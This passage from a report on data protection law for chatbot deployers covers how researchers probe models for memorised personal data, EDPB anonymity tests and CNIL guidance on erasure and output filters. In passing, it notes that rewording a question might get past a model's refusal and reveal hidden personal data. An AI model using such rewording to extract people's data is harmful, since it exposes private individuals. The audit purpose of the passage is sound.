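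A deployer can't run Staufer's test on a typical commercial chatbot model, because chat APIs won't score a sentence the customer supplies. At most, they give probabilities for text the model generates. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the test for such models. They send the model a sentence ending in a fragment, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and tell it to output only the corrected last word. They try 21 fragments, of which one is the first two characters of the true value and the rest are random. With five wordings, checking one fact takes 105 queries. Their tool then measures which answers come up most often and how strongly they dominate.

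One experiment tested three open models and five models accessed by API (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A) on 50 properties of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models' answers were much more concentrated on one value for famous people than for invented names. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, while a random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries.

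Next, 303 residents of 19 EU countries checked what GPT-4o produced for their own names, each choosing three properties. The top answer was right 45% of the time overall, but accuracy varied widely by property. Sex or gender was right for 94% of those who chose it, and hair and eye colour for over 70%. Residence was right for 7 people out of 24, occupation for 2 out of 30, date of birth for about 4%, and phone number for none of the four who chose it.

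These figures have several limitations. The prompts contain the first two letters of the right answer, and "bl" is a big hint if the question is about eye colour. Staufer and Morehouse subtract the results for a generic "this person", which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. The participants also judged the answers themselves and mostly avoided sensitive properties. Because the tool tends to cut long values down to their first word, it can hardly test a street address.

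*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a much larger API study, put about 1,300 ordinary factual questions to 201 models from 27 vendors. The original set had 345 questions about computer scientists, which asked for the person's subfield and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Li left out AI researchers, because training data cover them unusually well, and people with very common names. Across 93 open models of known size, accuracy on the full question set rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, and size explained 91% of the variation. This is much stronger evidence for an effect of size than Staufer's. However, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

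There is a fair chance that a given model retains little about a surveyor with a small web presence. But this surveyor has a screenshot showing his correct address, so that likelihood alone isn't enough to decide his case.

### Recall, inference and invention

A chatbot's statement about a person can be a memorised fact, a correct inference or an invention. For example, a correct inference might be that a surveyor speaks Dutch, because most people with his surname do.

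More apparent leaks come from inference than researchers once assumed. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The models' training data are public, so the researchers could check what each model had processed. They also measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained. If a prompt includes a fax number that differs from the phone number in one digit out of ten, the overlap is about 0.9.

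The largest model correctly completed about 1% of email addresses when given the text that came just before them in the training data. The average overlap between prompt and address was 0.90 for those successes and 0.50 for the failures, and almost no successes remained once the researchers excluded prompts that revealed half the address or more. When they supplied only details such as a name, about 80% of the addresses that the models got right were at generic domains, mainly Gmail. These mostly followed a pattern like firstname.lastname, which a model can produce for someone who was never in its training data.

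Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk. This may not hold for current commercial models, since the models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters and memorisation tends to grow with size. Their conclusion also doesn't explain the famous people's birthdays, which nobody could infer from a name. Still, the website should check whether the buyer's question already contained part of the address, perhaps in the name of the surveyor's firm.

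There is a statistical explanation for why language models invent facts about people. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It proves that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should invent about a fifth of the birthdays it outputs. This is because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many similar facts are missing from the data, and the model generates plausible text about those too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on errors from the same share, leaving aside replies like "I don't know", and observes that models seldom err on facts that come up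 often, such as Einstein's birthday. Further training can reduce invention, for example by making the model decline to answer, but the theory predicts the most errors about people who appear on only one or two web pages.

Whether a reply is true doesn't reliably show which of the three explanations applies. A model can memorise a false accusation from a web page, or recall a true one about a different surveyor with the same name. The website gets the same reply in each case. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that such tests establish associations, "not provenance".

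In David Rosenthal's test, a stable answer to a repeated question counts as a sign that the data are in the model, but Staufer and Morehouse found that models also repeat wrong answers. Many models kept giving "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number, especially for people who don't exist. To guard against this, the website can ask the same questions about several invented surveyors. If the model produces the fraud claim for all of them, the claim is weak evidence of what it retains about the real surveyor.

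Someone with access to the training data could search it for the surveyor's name. If no page links him to fraud, the model can't have memorised the claim from a page about him. The website's operator can only search the public web, which changes and may never have matched the training data. In the study of EU residents, GPT-4o was right about 61% of the details that participants had seen or put online and 32% of the others. An old web page with the surveyor's address would therefore make it more plausible that the model memorised the address, but wouldn't prove it.

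### What token probabilities would add

In Staufer and Morehouse's tests, the APIs for GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, while those for GPT-5, Grok-3 and Command A returned only text. For the latter three, the researchers had to count each answer as one vote, and they warn that the resulting scores are less reliable.

Suppose the website asks which city the surveyor lives in, and the model gives Antwerp a probability of 40% and Ghent, the right answer, 35%. At a temperature of 0, the reply is always Antwerp, so the test looks negative even though Ghent is almost as probable. If Ghent gets only 1% when the question is about invented surveyors, the model links this man's name to the city. Cases like this seem to be common. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama3-8B's top answer was right for 17.2%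 of the questions in one test, but the right answer was among its top five for 57.9%.

Probabilities are much less useful for separating memory from inference. When Luo and colleagues compared personal data from the training set with data the models had never processed, the probability of the correct answer rose with the overlap in much the same way for both. They also tested eight membership inference methods, which use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A deployer that gets token probabilities can therefore detect weaker associations, but it can't reliably tell whether the model memorized or inferred them.

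### What the website's test can establish

The website's operator should first repeat the buyer's question, using the same model version, instructions and settings as on the day of the screenshot. If the address appears in the answer, the system outputs the surveyor's personal data, whether or not the model memorised it. If the address still appears with retrieval and web search off, and the prompt did not hint at it, the model has most likely memorised it. The fraud claim could be an invention, memorised information about someone else or a false statement from the web, and the operator may never find out which.

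The result is of little use later without a record. Staufer and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, the model and its version, the times and the number of queries, along with a measure of how stable the answer was and a comparison with generic names. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted wanted much the same before using such output to support an erasure request. Each query also sends the surveyor's name to the provider again. The participants in their study had agreed to this, and the website should tell the surveyor before running hundreds of queries about him.

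A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose the website asks 300 times and the address never appears. If the attempts are independent, the website can be 95% confident that those prompts produce the address less than about 1% of the time. But a model that outputs the address once in 1,000 replies would pass this test 74% of the time, and if 1,000 buyers then asked, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got the address. Other wordings could produce it more often.

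A model's weights may contain information even if the model practically never produces it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models, including questions about who is married to whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal calculations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The models were small, and recognising a right answer with a classifier is not quite the same as finding a stored record. But the result supports Grasshoff and colleagues' warning that external tests can wrongly suggest that a model does not store someone's data.

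Refusals can also hide data. Li estimates that in heavily safety-tuned models, the provider's refusal policy can lower the share of questions answered by tens of percentage points below what the model could otherwise answer. If the chatbot declines to discuss private individuals, the website learns almost nothing about what the weights contain. A differently worded question or the provider's next version might reveal data that the refusal hid.

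Newer models can also retain more than older ones. Li regularly asks models about a hacking contest run by a Chinese university's Linux club. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described it as a contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, another company's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed 19 real ones. The website should therefore repeat its test whenever the provider changes the model. It can truthfully tell the surveyor that 300 queries to a named version on a given date did not produce his address, but it has no basis for saying that the model does not contain the address.

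## The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion and the deployer's duty to check

If the website's operator tests the model with retrieval switched off and it still produces the surveyor's address, the operator has evidence that the model retains his data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers how Europe's supervisory authorities should treat such evidence and what a company should check before it deploys a model that someone else trained.

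Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked for the opinion on 4 September 2024. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC is their lead authority, the one regulator that handles their cross-border cases. National authorities had no common position, and Hamburg's authority had declared in July that weights contain no personal data. The DPC wanted one answer for all of Europe, as it explained in *Irish Data Protection Commission welcomes EDPB opinion* (2024). It asked when a model is anonymous, how a company can rely on legitimate interests to train or deploy one, and how unlawful training affects a model's later use.

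The opinion does not bind companies. The EDPB wrote it for data protection authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate but still have to judge each case on its facts. Under Article 65, if an authority does not follow such an opinion, another authority can bring the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision. A court can disagree with both the authorities and the EDPB. The opinion is still probably the property website's best guide to what a regulator would expect. It hardly mentions rectification, so it helps more with the surveyor's address than with the fraud claim.

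### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB says that a trained model is not always anonymous, meaning free of personal data in its weights. Some models never qualify, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. In others, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Hamburg's argument about tokens does not establish anonymity, because the EDPB considers that encoded information can still relate to someone if software can recover it.

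On the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person whose data the developer used in training:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The authority must consider all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data, who has access to the model, the time and money an attack would take, and the available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than a public chatbot.

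The home buyer got the surveyor's address by asking a plain question. If the address came from the weights, the model fails the second condition, and failing for one person is enough to mean the model is not anonymous. Filtering the chatbot's replies would not make it anonymous, because a filter does not prevent direct extraction from the weights. Keeping the weights private helps, but the provider is also one of the parties that might extract the data.

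The test may reach beyond memorised text. It covers personal data about people in the training set, and the EDPB accepts that inaccurate data inferred by a model can count as personal data. If the provider trained on any page about the surveyor, even a fraud claim the model invented might therefore count against the model. Hardly any general chatbot could pass the test under that reading, so an authority may well prefer a narrower one.

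A company that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB tells authorities to look at how the company chose and filtered its sources, how it tested the model, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that the measures worked, it can find a breach of the accountability principle, which requires the company to be able to demonstrate compliance. This weakens Markus Wünschelbaum's argument that a regulator cannot fine a company over personal data that are only "probable", because the company could be in breach without anyone proving what its model contains.

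In 2024 the EDPB relied on a ten-year-old opinion for its technical criteria on anonymisation, which its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Following *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB accepts that data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But a firm that processes data on another organisation's behalf has to judge whether the data are anonymous from that organisation's perspective. If the provider is the website's processor, it could not treat a conversation about the surveyor as anonymous just because it cannot identify him itself.

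### When the provider trained the model unlawfully

Suppose the provider had no legal basis for training on the surveyor's pages, the model retains his address, and the website deploys the model. The EDPB discusses a scenario much like this. Each controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so an authority would first establish who is a controller for what, and then assess the training and the deployment separately. The provider's breach does not automatically make the deployment unlawful, but the website cannot dismiss the breach as only the provider's problem, which Hamburg's view would allow. National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

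The scenario does not fit an API customer perfectly. The EDPB describes the second company as having "acquired" the model and processing the personal data "by itself", which sounds more like a firm that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. The website could argue that only the provider stores and runs the weights. It would still have to justify showing the model's replies to home buyers, which would be hard without asking where the model came from. The law firm Alston & Bird warns in *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* that deployers can face enforcement if they skip the assessment.

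An authority should consider whether the deployer made "an appropriate assessment" of whether the provider developed the model by processing personal data unlawfully. The EDPB suggests checking the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. A deployer would struggle to claim it was unaware of an infringement after a public ruling against the provider.

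The assessment must be more thorough when the deployment creates more risk for people in the training data, but the EDPB sets no fixed levels. A manufacturer that uses the API to sort invoices by product code might reasonably search for rulings against the provider, read its documentation and write a page of notes. The property website invites questions about named professionals, so its operator should also ask how the provider filters out home addresses and handles objections, and test the model with some names before launch. A service that used the model to vet prospective tenants would need to do considerably more.

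If the website relies on legitimate interests, unlawful training counts against the website when it weighs those interests against the surveyor's. The seriousness of the provider's breach matters, and so do technical safeguards. The EDPB mentions filters and access limits that the developer built in and the deployer "cannot circumvent or influence". An API customer's lack of control, usually a handicap, can help here, because a filter that nobody at the website can switch off protects the surveyor even if the website is careless. The filter deserves less weight if it has already let his address through.

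The provider may also have to tell the website about an erasure. Article 19 requires a controller that erases or corrects personal data to inform each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB says only that this duty "may" be relevant between a developer and a deployer. If the website uses the model through an API, it is unclear whether it counts as a recipient, because it receives the model's replies but not its weights.

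If the provider trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to operating the model and that the unlawful training should not affect later use. The website would still need a legal basis for processing personal data in its prompts and logs, but the provider's breach would not affect the lawfulness of that processing. This is close to Hamburg's conclusion, except that someone has to prove the model is anonymous first. The provider's assertion alone is not enough, and the surveyor's screenshot may be evidence that the model is not anonymous.

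### Checking training data that the deployer cannot see

An API customer normally has no access to training data, so it is unclear how it could assess whether the provider obtained the data lawfully. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concede that even companies that scrape the web or acquire a scraped dataset may struggle to determine whose data they hold, but the EDPB insists that they must still meet the accountability principle. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but complains that the requirements do not always reflect it. This criticism seems even stronger for an API customer, which is a step further from the data.

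One reply is that the 2024 opinion calls for an assessment, not certainty. The website can find out in an afternoon whether a regulator has publicly ruled against the provider. It can also ask the provider for documents. A well-organised provider should have some to send, because the EDPB says authorities should ideally check what a developer has told deployers about its measures against identification and the remaining risks.

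Deployers can also consult the summary of training content that providers of general-purpose models must publish under Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's template requires providers to list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. The website might learn from this that the provider scraped a large property portal. The summary probably would not name the small directory that printed the surveyor's address, and a list of sources does not show that the provider had a legal basis for using them.

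Disclosure may become more detailed. In the scraping guidelines, the EDPB calls it good practice to publish the domains and URLs of scraped pages, where possible, in a searchable format and with collection dates. The website could then look up the page with the surveyor's address in that list. But this is a recommendation in a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026.

A contract can fill some of the gaps. The website can ask the provider to warrant that it had a legal basis for training and to report any regulator's finding or order that affects the model. A large provider will rarely change its standard terms for a small customer, and a warranty proves little about what happened during training. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law, and the EDPB does not treat even that declaration as conclusive.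 Notice of an order would be more useful than a warranty because the website could act on it.

The website still cannot verify the training for itself. The law firm Sidley, in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), suggests that developers investigate datasets they acquire from others, because developers are responsible for how they use that data. By the same logic, a website that gets no answers from its provider should record that and consider whether another provider would tell it more.

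A provider's dealings with regulators are a further clue, but they are easy to misread. In September 2026 the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss products with the DPC before launch, and the DPC tries to influence their design. According to the summary *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the supervision covered about 180 AI products and services from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and most engagements led to recommendations. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it consulted the DPC even if the DPC never approved its training. The website's operator should ask what the DPC recommended and what the provider changed.

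The DPC describes the report as both guidelines for controllers and a record of its work. It pays particular attention to transparency and to legitimate interests as a basis for training. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency issues. The DPC also told companies that explaining processing afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people before it starts. For the website, this means preparing its privacy notice before the chatbot goes live.

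Deployers can also ask a more specific question, which is whether the provider trained its model on private messages. In the most recent Irish statement, on 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that they would have obtained through AI agents and similar tools. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR. A deployer that knew about such training and ignored it could hardly call its assessment appropriate.

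### Measures that count in the balancing test

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) restates that legitimate interests are a valid legal basis only under three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The controller should assess and document all three before the processing starts. If the third step, the balancing test, seems to go against the controller, it can add safeguards to change the result. The table lists the main safeguards from the 2024 opinion and who could adopt them where the deployer has only API access.

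| Safeguard | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|
| Leaving out risky sources and websites that object to scraping | Provider |
| Replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones | Provider |
| Waiting between collection and training, so that people can exercise their rights | Provider |
| Offering an opt-out without conditions | Provider for training; deployer for its own data |
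| Granting erasure even where no Article 17(1) ground applies | Each for the data it controls |
| Letting people report memorised data and the prompts that bring them out | Both |
| Filtering outputs to prevent the storage or generation of personal data | Both |
| Making it easier or faster to have personal data erased from the model's outputs | Each for the outputs it keeps |
| Further training that tries to remove or suppress personal data | Provider |
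| Publishing the balancing test | Each for its own processing |

The EDPB thus gives companies credit in the balancing test for output filters, which a deployer can build itself. But a filter that helps a company pass that test does not necessarily satisfy Article 17. The test determines whether the company may carry out some processing at all, considering everyone it affects, whereas Article 17 gives one person a right to have particular data erased. The EDPB also warns companies not to confuse these safeguards with steps that the GDPR requires anyway. If the surveyor is entitled to erasure, the website must grant it and cannot also count it as a safeguard in the balancing test.

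Suppose the website blocks all home addresses in its chatbot's replies, and the balancing test comes out in its favour. The surveyor then objects because a former client has been threatening him. Under Article 21, the website has to demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing to process his address in particular, and it is hard to think of any. He therefore has a ground for erasure even though the general balancing test was sound. His address may still be in the weights behind the filter, and the EDPB does not settle in its 2024 opinion whether blocking the address in replies could ever count as erasing it.

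### Orders to delete a dataset or a model

According to the EDPB, an authority that finds that a provider trained a model unlawfully can fine the provider, temporarily limit the processing, or order the provider to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the provider to erase the whole dataset, the model itself or both, provided that this is proportionate. Authorities can also order the erasure of personal data without a request from the person.

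An authority deciding what is proportionate may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider remedies such as retraining. One surveyor's address would hardly justify deleting a model, but training on millions of people's data without any legal basis might. The EDPB does not mention the effect on customers, but its list of factors is open, and a provider would surely point out how many businesses depend on the model.

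If an authority ordered the provider to delete the model, the website's chatbot would stop working as soon as the provider switched the model off, because the website has no copy. Any fine-tuned version would probably be lost too, because it consists of the base model's weights or depends on them. A temporary ban on running the model would also stop the chatbot immediately. The website would not be a party to the order, so it might get no warning unless its contract required the provider to give notice. By contrast, a firm that had downloaded an open model could keep running its copy unless an authority also took action against that firm.

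Milder orders could leave the surveyor's problem unsolved. If the provider only has to erase his pages from the dataset, the existing model may keep producing his address. If the provider also has to retrain the model, the website's operator will eventually receive a new version and should test again.

The website can prepare by keeping its instructions, retrieval index and fine-tuning examples in a form that works with another provider's model. This would get the chatbot running again but might not satisfy the surveyor's request, because the new provider may have trained on the same web pages.

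## France's guidance on answering a request: retrain, filter or refuse

The EDPB did not say whether blocking an address in a chatbot's replies can count as erasing it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, comes closer to an answer in its guidance of 5 January 2026. It wants the controller to retrain the model if that is proportionate. If retraining would be disproportionate, filtering the outputs can be an acceptable response to a request for erasure or rectification, or to an objection. The controller can refuse some requests altogether.

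CNIL wrote the guidance for developers, so most of the steps are the provider's job. They are also only recommendations. In its *Summary of contributions* (2024) on earlier guidance in the same series, CNIL explained that controllers may deviate from its advice if they can justify their choices. A provider with its EU headquarters in Ireland answers mainly to the Irish DPC, which might take a different view. Still, the guidance helps the property website decide what to ask its provider for and what to tell the surveyor.

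### Finding the surveyor's data

If the model is anonymous, the surveyor has rights over the training data but not over the model. CNIL doesn't expect many chatbot models to qualify as anonymous, because it considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data that someone can extract.

CNIL's *Développement des systèmes d'IA*, a checklist for developers, also allows that a system built around a non-anonymous model might fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make the likelihood of re-identifying anyone insignificant. The developer has to show this by attacking its own system, and reassess it regularly. The website can't rely on this, because its chatbot gave the surveyor's address to a buyer who wasn't attacking the system.

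The provider then has to look for the surveyor's data in the model. If it still has the training data, CNIL suggests finding his data there first, then testing whether the model retained what the pages contained. If it no longer has the training data, it can use its knowledge of the kinds of data it used to guess what the model might have retained. CNIL also recommends an internal procedure for querying the model with a list of selected prompts.

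The surveyor can help by sending his screenshot or the address of a web page that mentions him. The provider may use this information only to handle his request, and it can demand proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who he is. Namesakes are a difficulty here, which several providers raised in a consultation that CNIL held before finalising the guidance, according to CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). The consultation drew 62 responses, including 28 from companies and only three from civil society associations.

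What the provider should tell the surveyor depends on what it finds:

- If the model has memorised his data, the provider confirms this. If he asks for a copy, it gives him the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs that contain his data.
- If it can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, it tells him that memorisation is possible.
- If he is in the training data, it confirms that it used his data for training and that the model may have stored them.
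- If it can't identify him at all, it says so and explains what further information would help.

Before anyone considers retraining the model, the website should check whether the address came from its own directory of surveyors, where it can delete the entry itself. One respondent to the consultation proposed keeping personal data separate in retrieval indexes like this one, because an index is easier to change or rebuild than a model.

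CNIL also wants controllers to tell people how they have interpreted a request. "We have deleted your data" could mean that the provider removed the surveyor's pages from the dataset for its next model, while the current model still produces his address. Unless the provider explains this, he might drop a complaint he would otherwise pursue.

### When retraining is out of proportion

CNIL weighs two considerations. The first is how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do. This includes harm from false outputs, such as a model wrongly attributing criminal conduct to someone or presenting a living person as dead. The surveyor's fraud claim fits this description well. The second is the controller's freedom to conduct a business, which depends on whether a remedy is practicable and on the computing, staff, money and environmental damage it would involve.

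In one of CNIL's two examples, a large language model trained on many public sources gives users correct information about the roles of certain public figures. One of these figures asks to be erased from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, and CNIL concludes that the provider may in principle reject the request.

In the other example, a developer trained a model on real cases to help insurance companies. The developer did not anonymise the model because that would have reduced its performance. A claimant discovers that certain questions make the model output details of the financial settlement of their claim. Here, CNIL concludes that the controller must in principle propose solutions.

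| | Public figure | Insurance claimant | Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public functions | Financial settlement of a claim | Home address and a false fraud claim |
| Use of the data to the model's users | Accurate information about public life | None mentioned | Little, and the fraud claim misleads them |
| Request | Erase the person from the model | Erase the data from the model | Erase the address and correct the claim |
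| Cost of retraining | Very high | Not mentioned | Very high |
| Result | Provider may in principle refuse | Controller must in principle offer solutions | CNIL has no example |

The examples differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference decides the outcome. CNIL mentions the cost of retraining only in the first, but if cost were enough to justify refusal, a provider could refuse everyone, since retraining a large model costs the same whether a minister or a surveyor asks. The public's interest in the data and the lack of obvious harm to the public figure presumably matter too. If so, the provider couldn't use the first example to refuse a minister who only wanted a home address removed.

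The surveyor's case is much closer to the claimant's. He is a private individual, the data about him are of little use to buyers, and he can show that the model outputs them. The claimant had not objected to being in the training data, and CNIL does not hold this against them, so the surveyor shouldn't be penalised for not objecting to training he had probably never heard of. But the claimant is entitled only to "solutions", which need not include retraining.

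Respondents to the consultation had asked for clearer criteria. One suggested adding how often people make such requests and how much retraining might affect the model's performance. The final guidance includes neither factor, although the insurance example suggests that a developer who keeps personal data in a model for the sake of performance must handle the resulting requests.

CNIL also warns that controllers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if techniques for identifying people in models or for unlearning improve. The provider should therefore record the requests it refuses, and the surveyor could reasonably ask again in a year or two.

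### Periodic retraining and filters in the meantime

Retraining a model for one surveyor is hard to justify, so CNIL suggests collecting requests and handling them in one training run. If a run costs €20 million and covers 10,000 requests, each request costs €2,000. If the provider was going to train a new model anyway, the only extra cost is finding and removing the pages, which should be far less.

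A company told CNIL in the consultation that most commercial models already get regular updates, which weakens a commercial provider's claim that retraining would cost too much. However, some updates only train the old weights further, so removing the surveyor's pages from the dataset may not remove his address from the model.

The respondents disagreed about how often a provider should retrain. Some considered retraining generally disproportionate, at least for general-purpose models. Others thought retraining for every request or every two months would be too much, but every six months might be reasonable. CNIL did not set an interval. In its checklist, it tells developers to plan for retraining "in principle" and to document their reasons if they find it disproportionate.

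A six-month retraining cycle is too long for the GDPR's deadlines. Even with the extension, the provider must answer a request of 3 March by 3 June, but the next training run might not start until September. If requests arrive evenly over the cycle, half of them will wait more than three months for the next run to start. CNIL therefore suggests using filters until then. In *AI and GDPR* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the guidance, CNIL mentioned allowing "flexible timelines", but it can't extend a deadline set by the regulation. With a working filter, the provider at least has some action to report by June.

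After retraining a model, the provider should pass it on to its users and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. Many APIs let customers stay on an older version for a while, and firms often do because a new one can break their software. The property website would need a good reason to stay on a version that its provider had replaced partly to remove people's data.

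A provider could avoid retraining under this scheme by deleting its training data. Retraining is an option only if the controller still has the data, and CNIL accepts that a controller that can't identify people in the data need not keep it just to answer requests. Most commercial providers will want to keep their data for the next model, so this gap may matter more for smaller developers.

If retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs. The controller must demonstrate that the filter is effective and robust, by which CNIL means that people cannot circumvent it. Taken literally, this is a very demanding standard. CNIL also acknowledges that a filter leaves the data in the model. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure for cases where every other option is disproportionate. Most respondents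 on this point supported answering requests with filters, though one trade association doubted their effectiveness.

CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A general rule might replace every home address in the chatbot's replies with a placeholder, using software that recognises names, addresses and similar details in text. This would also protect surveyors who have never written to the website. A blacklist protects only those who ask, and the website has to store and secure the names on it. If the chatbot will then discuss every surveyor in town except one, a user may guess that he objected. CNIL asks controllers who do use a blacklist to assess whether the list makes it easier to work out whose data were in the training set.

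General rules suit systems that have no reason to produce personal data. The property website's chatbot is supposed to recommend surveyors, so it can't remove all names. It could remove home addresses and refuse to discuss anyone's disciplinary record, sending buyers to the professional body's public register instead. That would deal with both the surveyor's complaints without putting his name on a list.

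### What the provider should give the deployer

According to CNIL, the most robust filters work on the system around the model. The provider must ensure these filters are in place, whether it or its customers run them. The provider should also give the deployer "the means to implement those measures" so that the deployer can meet its own obligations.

This is probably the most useful recommendation in the guidance for a firm with only API access. CNIL does not list the means, but the website could reasonably ask for a filter setting in the API, a contact who accepts screenshots and prompts as evidence, and notice when a new model takes account of earlier requests. The website could cite the recommendation in a letter or a contract negotiation, but could not enforce it against the provider.

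CNIL has been slow to deliver the detail it promised on who is responsible for what. The 2024 draft of the guidance excluded outputs that were the deployer's responsibility. After respondents disagreed about this passage, CNIL deleted it and said later guidance would cover the matter. In July 2025, CNIL announced recommendations for the second half of that year on the responsibilities of model designers, reusers and integrators. The January 2026 guidance still described a sheet on dividing responsibility between provider and deployer as coming "soon". Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists clarifying how the GDPR applies to non-anonymous models among the work planned for 2026.

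CNIL's *Artificial intelligence*, the English-language list of its publications on the subject, includes no such sheet up to 3 December 2026. A French version could come out before its translation, but a deployer should not count on having this guidance yet. In August 2026 CNIL updated a related tool, which traces which open-weights models derive from which, but this doesn't help a customer whose provider keeps its weights private. TrustArc, a privacy software company, reports that for AI agents CNIL recommends working out each party's role before deployment rather than after an incident. The website could sensibly do the same for its chatbot.

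### Whether cost can defeat a right

One respondent to the consultation disputed that a controller could ever refuse retraining as disproportionate, since the GDPR contains no explicit basis for this. The wording supports this objection. Article 17(3) lists the exceptions to erasure, and cost is not one of them. Article 17(2) does allow for cost when a controller that has made data public must tell other controllers about an erasure request, and Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this would take disproportionate effort. Neither provision excuses the controller from erasing the data itself.

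CNIL's answer relies on the right to object, which a controller can override by showing compelling legitimate grounds. Recital 4 of the GDPR adds that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including the freedom to conduct a business. This argument is decent for objections but much weaker if the provider had no legal basis for training on the surveyor's pages, because Article 17 requires erasure of unlawfully processed data without weighing interests. Article 16 has no balancing test for rectification either.

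In the law journal article *Algorithms that forget* (2023), Juliussen, Rui and Johansen go further than the objecting respondent. They argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee, so a request for it "has a legal basis in Art. 17" and a controller that wants to comply fully with the GDPR should carry it out. Grasshoff and colleagues contrast the article with CNIL's position.

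Both steps of this argument are open to question. Exact unlearning methods also come with formal guarantees. One method divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose part contained the deleted page. But a provider has to build its model this way from the start, so Juliussen and colleagues may still be right about most existing chatbots.

The second step is less convincing. Article 17 requires the controller to erase the data, but it doesn't require the method to come with a mathematical proof. If a less demanding method removed the surveyor's address so thoroughly that no reasonable effort could recover it, a court might well accept that. But without a standard way to verify unlearning, the provider would struggle to prove it had complied.

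If the rules ignored cost, one person's valid request could oblige a provider to spend millions or withdraw a service that many people use. But if providers can cite cost as a reason to refuse, the one that makes its model hardest to correct has the best excuse. CNIL partly addresses this by pointing to Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection in from the design stage and so to anticipate technical difficulties. CNIL also limits the excuse to the model itself. Deleting the surveyor's pages from a training dataset is much easier, particularly if he supplies information that identifies him, and the cost of retraining is no reason to leave them there.

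CNIL lets an organisation decline a request if it is not the controller in question, so the website may be able to decline requests about the model's training. But it still has to deal with its chatbot's replies, and a rule that removes home addresses from them would take little effort.

### The Commission's proposal for sensitive data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the "remove or else protect" approach to the GDPR, for sensitive data only. This data, which the GDPR calls "special categories", includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies.

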